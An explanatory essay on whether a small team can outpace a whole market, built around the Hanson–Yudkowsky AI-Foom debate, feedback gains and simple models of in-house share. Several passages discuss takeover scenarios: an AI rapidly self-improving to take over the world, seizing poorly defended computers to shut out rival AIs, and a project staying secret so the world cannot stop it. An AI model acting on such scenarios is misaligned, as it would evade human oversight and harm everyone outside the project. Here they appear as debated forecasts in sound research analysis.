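# Can a small team outpace a whole market in developing a technology, and what the answer implies for feedback loops

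## The question and its terms

Economists of innovation and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) both ask whether a single organisation can develop a technology faster than everyone else working on it combined. In November 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the question concrete in a blog post about an imaginary company called UberTool Corp. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and the long argument that followed between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

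Hanson began with ordinary toolmaking. Tool A "aids" tool B if people use A when they improve B. Sometimes these links form a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. When a machinist uses a lathe to cut more accurate parts for the next lathe, the circle is about as short as it can be. When the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set of tools can improve very quickly for a time, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and by his count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

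UberTool claims to have found a set of tools ready for such a storm and plans to spend millions on starting one in private. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering this plan. The prize is so large that even a tiny probability of success might justify the investment, and he asked what would convince the investor that the probability was even that high. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the first animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash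 flows, because people who really believed in such a plan would not behave that way.

Over the next few days Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart's computer laboratory of the 1960s as a historical candidate, and then turned to AI. Some people feared that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would rapidly improve itself and take over the world. In his 15 November 2008 post *Friendly Teams*, Hanson asked what made that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario was not.

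In this argument, a team is small if it does only a minor part of the work on which its technology's progress depends, so even a company with five thousand engineers can be small. The market consists of the rival firms, laboratories, suppliers and users outside the team, linked by trade, publication, hiring and imitation.

### What "outpace" can mean

A team might outpace a market by being first to one invention, by holding a lead for years, or by having a lead that grows because each advance helps produce the next. UberTool's plan requires a growing lead, but people often argue for the plan with examples of teams that were only first to an invention.

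Lawnmowers, which Hanson used as an example of a competitive product, show the difference between being first, keeping a lead and widening it. A firm that brings out a mower whose battery lasts twice as long as any other is first, but it has no lasting lead if its rivals take the machine apart and sell something similar by the following summer. If better engineers and loyal dealers keep the firm's mower one season ahead of the rest for ten years, the firm has a lasting lead, but that lead is still one season long in the tenth year. It does not grow because owning the best mower does not help the firm design the next one. For the lead to grow, the firm would need something like private design software that shortened the work on each new mower and also on the next version of the software.

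An exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky already contains much of the later argument. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, including unequal resources, leaks of information between rivals, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted them all and proposed another, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on recursivity and on the tendency of earlier wins to bring later ones. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than human teams with tools do.

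Lasting leads do occur. Yudkowsky's example was the investor Warren Buffett, who earned a higher return than the economy at large for decades without other investors putting in enough money to compete the advantage away. Reinvestment widened the gap in wealth, but nothing in the example would make the rate of return itself rise, and his company, Berkshire Hathaway, did not take over the economy.

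A lead can be measured as a distance or a time, and the two can give different impressions of the same race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following country in AI and separates the capability gap (how much better the leader's systems are) from the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now). The time the follower needs to catch up is a third quantity. Gan's follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the passage of knowledge from leader to follower, which adds less as the gap closes because less remains to copy. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has stopped altogether. To reproduce both figures, Gan's model must attribute about 81% of the follower's initial progress to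 diffusion. The six and twelve months are judgments and the 81% is derived from them, so none of the three is a measurement. They still show why a government deciding whether it can safely slow its own industry needs to know more than how many months ahead it is.

### Feedback loops and the gain k

In a feedback loop, people or machines use improved tools to improve the tools again. How far the loop goes depends on how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky wrote this quantity as *k*, a symbol he borrowed from nuclear physics.

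In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which escape and some of which split other atoms. The average number of new fissions that one fission causes is *k*. On 2 December the team drew out a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. After a last pull of twelve inches the neutron intensity kept rising, doubling every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes. *k* was 1.0006. At 0.9994 each generation of fissions would have been slightly smaller than the one before, and the chain would have died out.

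With tools the arithmetic is the same. If *k* is 0.5, an improvement worth 10 units leads to another worth 5, then to one worth 2.5, and the total levels off at 20. If *k* is 1.1, the 10 units lead to 11, then to 12.1, and the improvements keep growing until *k* falls. Yudkowsky's example of a loop that stops almost at once was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. Run on its own source code, it might make itself 50% faster, but only once, because the faster compiler is no better at finding further speed-ups.

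He called the comparison with uranium inexact, and it is. One uranium atom is much like another, whereas an engineer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Every round needs a new idea, and the ideas may get harder to find. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds that difficulty into the definition. His version of *k* is a ratio,

R = χa / σ,

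where *a* is the boost that better AI could give to further AI research, χ is the fraction of the boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1, and they fade when it is below.

The ratio R does not include speed. In the simplest form of Burtsev's model, a laboratory that doubles its budget makes faster progress without changing R, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may at first be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests looking at effort instead. It counts a gain as recursive when a system helps to build the next one, and the next one either needs less work for a similar improvement or improves more with the same resources. In *The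 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tentatively conclude, from what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that AI's current feedback loops are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own, though they seem to be strengthening.

### Local and global loops

A feedback loop is local if it runs inside one organisation and leaves the others behind. A global loop runs through the whole market. For example, one firm's better tool may be used in a second firm's work, and the results may return to the first firm through a supplier or a published paper.

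The main connection between the firms is spillover, the benefit that others get from a team's research without paying for it in full. Yudkowsky doubted that Einstein died with even 0.1% of the value he had created. Burtsev lists some of the channels between AI developers: they watch their competitors, exchange scientific results, reuse software and hire from the same pool of people. Spillovers shrink a team's lead, but they can also drive a global feedback loop.

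Suppose, for example, that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.6 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at the other. Either laboratory's gains would die out if it worked alone, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 1, but together they get 1.1 units from every unit, so the gains grow. Burtsev proves the general result that a network of any number of research groups can amplify its own progress even when no member could do so alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that recursive improvement can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, and need not mean one AI rewriting its own code.

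The debaters called a very fast local loop "foom". Yudkowsky expected AI at some stage to make a fast, local jump in capability, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, that would produce a system far more capable than anything else around. He later allowed that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the system became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years, with difficulty. By his account, most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

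### The 2008 debate and its stakes

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued through the last weeks of 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky met for a public debate in 2011. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had written that sufficiently capable machines could help design still more capable ones, and Yudkowsky credited him with the idea.

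Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would have almost no precedent. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance at less than 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. He derived neither figure, and they are best read as a sign of how differently the two men reasoned. Hanson relied on what economists had learned about growth, which many people had tested on many cases. Yudkowsky relied on his own account of how evolution and human brains search for good designs, and held that past growth rates are a poor guide once the thing doing the searching can redesign itself.

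If improvement loops are local, one group's choices could decide the outcome for everyone, and a forecaster should study what that group wants and how careful it is. If they are global, many actors advance together and no single group's intentions determine the outcome. Hanson complained that people who overestimate the likelihood of the local case draw attention away from other futures that also need it, though he did not object to people working on the local case. Yudkowsky argued that even if a whole economy of AI systems traded improvements with one another, biological humans would fall behind because they could not install those improvements in themselves. He therefore did not find a global loop reassuring, since the many actors advancing together might not include people.

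Companies have since adopted the idea as a plan. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a firm named Recursive, whose stated business is safe, self-improving superintelligence, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic warning that both it and OpenAI, his earlier employer, were racing towards the same thing. However, two or more companies in a race are not one UberTool, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether any such company could pull away from the rest.

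Growth can be "global" and still be fast. In 2008 Hanson thought the world economy might one day enter a new mode of growth, doubling every week to every month. A later post of his, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes to dispute its conclusions, has the economy doubling every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years today. If output doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, and this would not require any firm to be far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky suggested reserving the word "foom" for things that go very fast relative to the observer. He pointed out that humanity is already in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, though the pace does not seem ridiculous to the people inside it.

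## Why a market usually out-innovates one team

Hanson (2008) began his case for the market with Engelbart's laboratory, which seemed to have everything UberTool would need. In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, he credited it with skilled people, an early grasp of how computer tools could improve one another, and a plan to act on it. In a follow-up, *Friendly Teams*, he pointed out that the laboratory had displaced almost nothing, and that its tools had not made its own staff radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because Engelbart already had the key insights and lacked the thousands of small ones that a tool also needs. Those usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users.

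For example, editing text on a screen is one large idea, but a word processor that people want to use also depends on details such as how far back "undo" should go, what happens when the printer jams halfway through a page, and which two commands typists keep confusing. Lawyers, novelists and newspaper editors run into different problems of this kind, and no single office will run into all of them.

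### Shared standards and accumulated content

New technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms. Hanson mentioned steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People learn which designs work better by comparing working versions. Network effects (a product becomes more useful as more people use it) and economies of scale then lock in the popular designs, and competitors turn to small variations on them. An improvement made at one firm then fits many other firms' products, while a firm with an unusual design has to make most of its improvements itself. Hanson concluded that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share enough standards to share improvements.

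He applied this to AI by distinguishing architecture from content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is its many small, separable ones. His definition of content included both facts, such as the capital of France, and anything within the architecture that helps the system direct its attention well.

Hanson then asked readers to imagine many AI developers with paying customers, a common architecture and shared content. Their systems improve mostly by gaining content, and the more content they have, the faster they gain more. The feedback loop in this scenario is global. The whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to picture one project far ahead of the others. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to how powerful architecture is in AI, and how many architectural insights people can find, and how quickly.

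Hanson's view had changed little eleven years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that a big idea usually needs many small matching ones before it works, which smooths out progress even in fields with big ideas. He also expected intelligence to consist of many tools that are not fully general, because most of the value in other kinds of tools comes from specific ones. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but the argument about teams and markets does not depend on that date.

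### What decides the winner's margin

Hanson did not claim that the market's advantage is the same size everywhere, and his fifteen factors help us judge when one firm might still finish far ahead.

Several of Hanson's factors concern resources. The margin grows if competitors start with unequal means, if each win helps pay for the next, or if the first to arrive can seize something for much less than it is worth and then defend it. It also grows with the time and money that firms spend before anyone compares their products. With more competitors, the best firm's margin over the second best shrinks while its margin over the average grows, just as the tallest person in a city is much taller than the average resident but barely taller than the second tallest.

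If a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, one firm may get them all right while the rest do not. With many small choices, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Suppose quality is the average of equally important choices, each of which a firm makes well or badly by chance. The typical spread between firms shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so it is ten times as wide with 4 choices as with 400. If buyers are very sensitive to quality, a small difference in it can decide which firms survive, but firms that serve different niches may all survive. Network effects can lead users to choose the same product regardless of its quality.

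Links between rivals mostly narrow the gap between leader and followers. If firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. Leaks let followers copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to understand and use. Firms that own large shares in each other care less about who wins, so they can tolerate a wider gap, but they also share more information. Antitrust action can stop a few firms from winning too much, but legal barriers to competitors sharing standards or inputs tend to widen the gap.

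Yudkowsky added "structure variance" to the list. Competitors with very different designs will get more varied results, and he thought the differences might also work against shared standards. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also said that people share more readily with those who have the same values. Engelbart was willing to give the mouse to fellow scientists, but AI projects with conflicting aims might be less willing to share. Many people can use one good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

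Hanson thought the gap between winners and losers was narrowing over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. His explanation is plausible, but these cases differ in too many ways to show which factor was responsible.

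### A race between one fast team and many slow ones

A simple model shows how much the number of competitors can matter. Suppose 100 teams are looking for the same invention, and each has a constant chance of finding it in any given week, however long it has already worked. If one team succeeds at rate *r* and its rivals' rates add up to *R*, the probability that the team comes first is

P = r / (r + R).

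Suppose one team is ten times as fast as each of its 99 rivals. Then *r* is 10, *R* is 99, and the fast team wins with probability 10/109, or about 9%. Each rival has less than a 1% chance, but together they have about 91%. The fast team would need to be 99 times as fast as each rival to have even odds.

The model treats every attempt as independent, although rivals often try the same things. Suppose the 99 slow teams follow only nine different approaches, and all the teams on one approach succeed or fail together. Then *R* falls from 99 to 9, and the fast team's chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%. Hanson's convergence therefore has a drawback, because the standards that help firms share improvements also make their attempts more alike.

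A constant chance of success is an even stronger assumption, because it implies that a team learns nothing from its earlier work. Suppose instead that the invention requires two discoveries in sequence, and that every team keeps its results secret. The fast team now wins about 36% of the time. With three discoveries, that rises to about 68%, because a slow team is less likely to get lucky three times in a row than once.

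The result changes again if every team announces each discovery at once. All the teams then start the next step together, and the fast team's chance of making the final discovery drops back to 9%. The field as a whole moves almost eleven times as fast as the fast team could alone. If the fast team keeps reading its rivals' discoveries but publishes none of its own, its chance in the two-step race is still only about 10%. In this model, the market's advantage comes from sharing at least as much as from numbers, and one team gains little by keeping its discoveries secret from rivals who share theirs.

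Adding up the teams' rates also assumes that work divides neatly. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and adding people cannot shorten the wait very much.

Coordination also takes time and effort. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 contains 4,950. In a story Yudkowsky retold, 43 people had a say in the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, and they debated it for more than a year to produce a couple of hundred lines of code. A market avoids some of these meetings because firms decide separately, but the firms duplicate work, make incompatible products and have to bargain with each other.

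Problems of this kind give a small team an advantage over a large organisation, but how much of one is debatable. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* questions Yudkowsky's apparent belief that a group as small as his own institute could build human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that nothing seems to happen when governments try to develop AI, though he allowed that this might change over the following decades. Even if he was right about governments, that is little evidence of how a large company would do.

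### Why AI might favour a small team

Yudkowsky's main argument was that AI might lack the sharing that gives a market its advantage. In a passage that Hanson quoted in his December 2008 post *Shared AI Wins*, Yudkowsky observed that nobody could buy a standard database of learned concepts and plug it into a new AI system. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, they in effect think in different languages. The second AI would usually find it easier to learn from examples than to import what the first had learned.

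He expected improvements to the programs themselves to be similarly hard to share. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him as saying that an AI can change its own source code much more easily than it can sell the change to another AI with different code. The "compound interest" on such changes would therefore stay with the AI that made them. He thought that even AIs with the same architecture would need a fair amount of work to exchange what they had learned, and that greater sophistication might at first make sharing harder.

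Yudkowsky also believed that about ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and sometimes thought that one or two important ones might be enough. As evidence, he noted that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human one, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human. He also credited the architecture of the human brain with letting humans outcompete species that had been accumulating useful habits for millions of years longer.

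Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson treated AIs as black boxes, much like people but cheaper and more numerous, and never considered what would happen if someone made the AIs themselves faster or better. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and Yudkowsky saw no physical reason why a brain could not run a million times faster. At that speed, a century of thought would take less than an hour. One team could then work through long chains of reasoning that many slower researchers could not divide among themselves, although experiments and manufacturing would still take time.

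Hanson replied by supposing that a project finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness and gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Twenty doublings multiply effectiveness by about a million. He thought this would still be nowhere near enough for one weak, unnoticed AI to overtake the world, so Yudkowsky's argument needed many more insights or much stronger ones.

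The insights also have to come in an unbroken chain. If each has a 90% chance of leading to the next, the chance of getting from the first to the twentieth is about 14%. In the AI research he had looked at, Hanson kept seeing a few old architectural ideas rearranged in systems that had too little content, and he asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights. Yudkowsky answered in another exchange that one should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then how large a group is likely to find them and how soon.

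### AlphaGo Zero and the record of deep learning

In 2017 the two men argued over AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that seemed to need no human content. It learned the board game Go without studying any human games and became stronger than any human player. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts Yudkowsky's argument that the program did without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge and played better as a result. He had understood Hanson to be relying on such knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains, and the program had overcome that barrier in three days. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content.

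Both had a point. AlphaGo Zero showed that a good architecture can make a large body of human knowledge unnecessary, at least in a game with fixed rules that a program can play against itself. In StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and many more possible situations, DeepMind's later program needed human games to get started. When AI Impacts asked Hanson in 2019 about progress in AI, he conceded that AlphaGo, the earlier program in the series, looked like a lump, but said it was no larger than the lumps in the previous seventy years of computing. The episode is also weak evidence about small teams, since DeepMind belonged to one of the world's richest companies.

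Large language models are a broader test of the disagreement. Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and content did turn out to matter a great deal. Developers train these models on a significant fraction of everything people have written. But Hanson had also backed Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc had almost no chance, and developers got the content for their models elsewhere.

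*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson was clearly right about sharing. AI developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, and they can sometimes combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. The two men had imagined an economy in which AIs traded with each other, whereas people do the trading now, but sharing between systems has still proved easier than Yudkowsky expected.

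The same review credits Hanson with the better forecast about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power that developers used in training doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. That supports Hanson's view of how AI improves, but it only partly supports the claim that a market out-innovates one team. When progress depends on vast training runs, fewer organisations can compete, and unequal resources are the first item on Hanson's own list of factors that widen the winner's margin. Sharing can also be rare even when it is technically easy, because nobody can average in the weights of a model whose owner keeps them private.

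How many insights all this took is harder to judge. The review cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways rather than a few large ones, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Yudkowsky has responded to this kind of scoring by saying that GPT-3 was simpler in design and worked across more subjects than even he had expected. The review found no clear prediction of this in the original debate. One reader commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that Hanson would not have accepted its interpretations of his predictions. The verdict on sharing is fairly secure, but the verdict on insights depends on what counts as an insight.

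Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, go further than Hanson and reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself far beyond everyone else. They expect machine intelligence to grow through many AIs and people interacting, and they think earlier major transitions in evolution were collective too. Their short essay argues from analogy, and Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the evolution of human brains.

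### Byrnes and the "brain in a box"

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, revived the case that a small group could outpace a market. He accepts that large language models depend on huge amounts of computing power and many engineering improvements. But he believes they will never become superintelligent and a different kind of AI will. On that view, the record of deep learning is weak evidence of how the decisive advance will come.

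Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning method. A fairly small genome has to hold the instructions for the whole brain. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found.

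If they find it, he guesses, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level abilities. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The AI would not need to improve itself to get there, because the new method would already be good enough when people first understood it. A small, obscure group could therefore gain an enormous lead before most of the world noticed.

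One objection is that, with billions of dollars at stake, someone would already have found such a method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but replies that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, go unnoticed for a long time, and that nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that his scenario is possible, but not that it is likely. He also gives no argument for his belief about the limits of language models, and his estimates of computing power and research time are guesses based on his understanding of the brain.

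Even if he is right about the method, it would not necessarily put one group ahead. By his own account, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system once the method was known, and the researchers most likely to find it publish their work openly. If thirty person-years are enough for the first group, a second group would need no more. Cheap training makes a small team's breakthrough more plausible but also easier to copy, so the group's lead would depend on how long it could keep the method secret and how much it could do in that time.

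Hanson and Byrnes read the evidence from the brain differently. In his conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness pointed to several modest brain improvements that made language and cultural evolution possible, rather than to a clear difference in architecture. On this account, people built rockets because they had accumulated so much knowledge from one another. He said his view would shift if he saw evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates, or examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

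## How much faster than everyone else a team would have to be

In his 2008 post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that Engelbart's laboratory could not have outrun the rest of the world. To explain why, he considered a private tool that makes a company's own staff 50% more productive. Most of the progress the company depends on still comes from outside, because other people design its chips, write most of its software and do most of the research it reads. If the company makes only 1% of the progress it uses, the tool speeds up only that 1%, and the company advances 0.5% faster.

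A lead of that size is easy to lose. Yudkowsky thought that corporations and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential by obstructing them, so a rival might gain more by cutting paperwork than the company gains from its secret tool.

Better tools also help people build the next ones, so he allowed for successive gains of 50%, 10% and 1%. Together these make the staff about 1.67 times as productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01). He compared the company with an outside world that has a thousand times as many minds. Even if the company produced 1% of the progress it uses, it would advance only about 0.67% faster.

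Yudkowsky gave no general formula, but a simplified one reproduces his figure. Let *s* be the team's in-house share, the fraction of the progress it uses that it produces itself. Let *m* be its private multiplier, the number of times more productive its own tools make it. If inside and outside progress simply add up, the team's speed compared with its speed before it had the tools is

V = (1 − s) + sm.

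The team matches the outside world when its own contribution, *sm*, equals the 1 − *s* that it gets from everyone else. That requires

m = (1 − s) / s.

| In-house share | Gain in speed from a 50% boost | Multiplier needed to match the outside world | Multiplier needed to go ten times as fast as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 | 901 |
| 10% | 5% | 9 | 91 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 3 | 37 |
| 50% | 25% | 1 | 19 |

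A team that matches the outside world still depends on its work. With a 10% share and a multiplier of 9, the team advances 1.8 times as fast as before, but half of that speed comes from other people's work. If the others stopped sharing, the team would advance at only 0.9 times its speed before it had its tools. The required multiplier also rises as the others improve, so if new tools make everyone outside three times as productive, the team needs a multiplier of 27 to match them.

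Yudkowsky described the company as choosing between giving its own people a 10% boost with a tool and selling the tool so that many people get the boost. If the company does 1% of the work its progress depends on, it advances 0.1% faster by keeping the tool. If it sells the tool to everyone who does that work, it advances 10% faster, but so do its rivals.

Hanson thought 10% was far too low for the effect of computers. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that people can reinvest in still better tools matter here, and that office work mostly does not produce them. The disagreement matters less than it seems for a company with a 1% share, because even if its tools made its staff ten times as productive, the company would advance only 9% faster.

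### When gains feed back

Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* gives a simple example of a feedback loop whose gains shrink. He imagined an optimising compiler that searches for ways to speed up a program until its time runs out. Running it on its own code makes it 20% faster, so it can search further in the same time on the next run. If the speedup grows in proportion to the amount of searching, which he called unrealistic, the second version is 24% faster than the original and the third is 24.8% faster. The improvement levels off at 25%.

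Here the feedback gain *k* is 0.2, since each improvement leads to another one-fifth as large. Whenever *k* is below 1, the total gain is the first gain multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*), so here it is 20% × 1.25, or 25%. Some loops also run into a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Kernels that already run at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, however capable the next AI is.

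For a team inside a market, the feedback is weaker still. Suppose *k* is the gain when everyone whose work matters has the improved tools. If only the team has them, each gain returns through the in-house share alone, so the effective gain is *sk*. The total is then the first gain multiplied by 1/(1 − *sk*), and the team's loop sustains itself only if

k > 1 / s.

To sustain its own feedback loop, a team with a 1% share needs a *k* above 100, one with 10% needs a *k* above 10, and one with 25% needs a *k* above 4. If *k* is 0.9, an improvement shared across the whole industry eventually grows tenfold, while one kept inside a team with a 10% share grows by about a tenth. If *k* is 2, the industry's loop sustains itself, but that team's loop dies out. Yudkowsky compared a small team's position to a reactor in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

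A large share doesn't help if *k* is too small. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a war game. It also had rules for inventing and changing rules, and it could apply these to themselves. Yudkowsky thought this loop was more closed than any before it. The program became champion at the war game, but its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract insight that lets people find good ideas quickly. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which had led him to build the Cyc database.

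### How the share can grow

So far the in-house share has stayed fixed, but a team that becomes more productive also produces a larger part of the progress it uses. Its new share is

sm / (1 − s + sm).

The best argument for the team is that each doubling of its productivity helps it more as its share of all progress grows. If it starts with a 10% share, the first doubling makes it advance only 10% faster. Once its productivity reaches 9 times its starting level, it produces half of all progress, and another doubling makes it advance 50% faster. At 81 times, its share is 90%, and improvements to its tools speed up nearly all of its progress.

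A growing share can also make a team's feedback loop self-sustaining. If *k* is 3, a team with a 10% share has an effective gain of 0.3, so its early improvements fade. The loop sustains itself once the share passes one-third, which happens at a multiplier of 4.5. The team could therefore stay below that share for years and then accelerate after one large advance, provided *k* had not fallen in the meantime as ideas became harder to find.

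In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky made the same argument using supply chains. A company like Engelbart's has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and its private tools cannot make either better or cheaper as long as others produce them. Building its own chip factory and power station would be very expensive, and Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart's loop would have sustained itself even then.

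He then considered molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. A molecular factory could use almost any matter as raw material and build its own solar cells. If it could also build more factories, its owner might need nothing from the outside economy. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days. If a hundred groups were racing to build such machines, a one-week lead might seem decisive.

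Yudkowsky gave two reasons why it might not be. The first is that the winner would still have to do a great deal of engineering to design weapons or some other means of governing. The second is that self-replication can arrive gradually. A factory might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need to buy one last expensive computer chip. A fixed supply of bought parts that could build one whole factory would then be enough for 1.33, 2, 10 or 100 factories, respectively. By the time one country reached 100%, others would be close behind and would still have their nuclear missiles.

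The race becomes less stable if the machines can do the engineering too. Yudkowsky imagined computer emulations of human researchers running at ten thousand times human speed, so that fifty minutes equal about a year of work. If one country finds a way to make its emulations 50% faster and keeps it secret for fifty minutes, its emulations gain about half a year of extra work, in which they might find further speed-ups. He did not believe in this particular future, but he thought that races would generally become less stable as competitors took over more of their own supply chains and research. He also conceded that if the countries traded enough of their research, most of what each used would come from outside, and a 50% advantage would not lead to a much larger one.

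Hanson thought people who imagine the future tend to expect too much self-sufficiency. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, he noted that self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build than ones in space, yet almost nobody wants to build them. A self-contained molecular factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, which would take far more advanced AI than anyone had. He added that innovation in each part of the modern world depends on advances in all the others. History supports him on that point, since a small tribe was largely self-sufficient and a modern country is not. But the essay described economies in which people do the work, and Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when they no longer have to.

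### Which share counts

In these formulas, a team's share depends on everything that feeds its progress, including chips, electricity, data and ideas, so its share of the people in its field can be a poor guide. Suppose an AI laboratory employs a fifth of all AI researchers and makes a fifth of the advances in algorithms. If half of the field's progress comes from better and more plentiful chips, which the laboratory buys, its in-house share is 10%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training AI models. An input's cost can differ from its contribution to progress, but the estimate suggests that counting researchers leaves out much of what feeds progress.

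Headcount can also exaggerate what the outside world achieves. If research output rises in proportion to the number of people, a team competing with a thousand times as many people must become a thousand times as productive to match them. If output rises only with the square root of the number, the team must become about 32 times as productive.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued again that adding researchers does little to speed up research. One of his examples was a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after four months, though Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the other side's discussions, which substantially weakened the evidence. Yudkowsky also argued that civilisation wastes much of its thinking, because people have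 to learn everything separately and explain their ideas in speech, and most of them do not work on science. He suspected that a moderately well-funded AI project could buy enough computing power to match the thinking that humanity actually applies to the relevant problems. That would make a very large multiplier possible, but it was a guess, and he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. Rivals with similar budgets could buy the same computing power.

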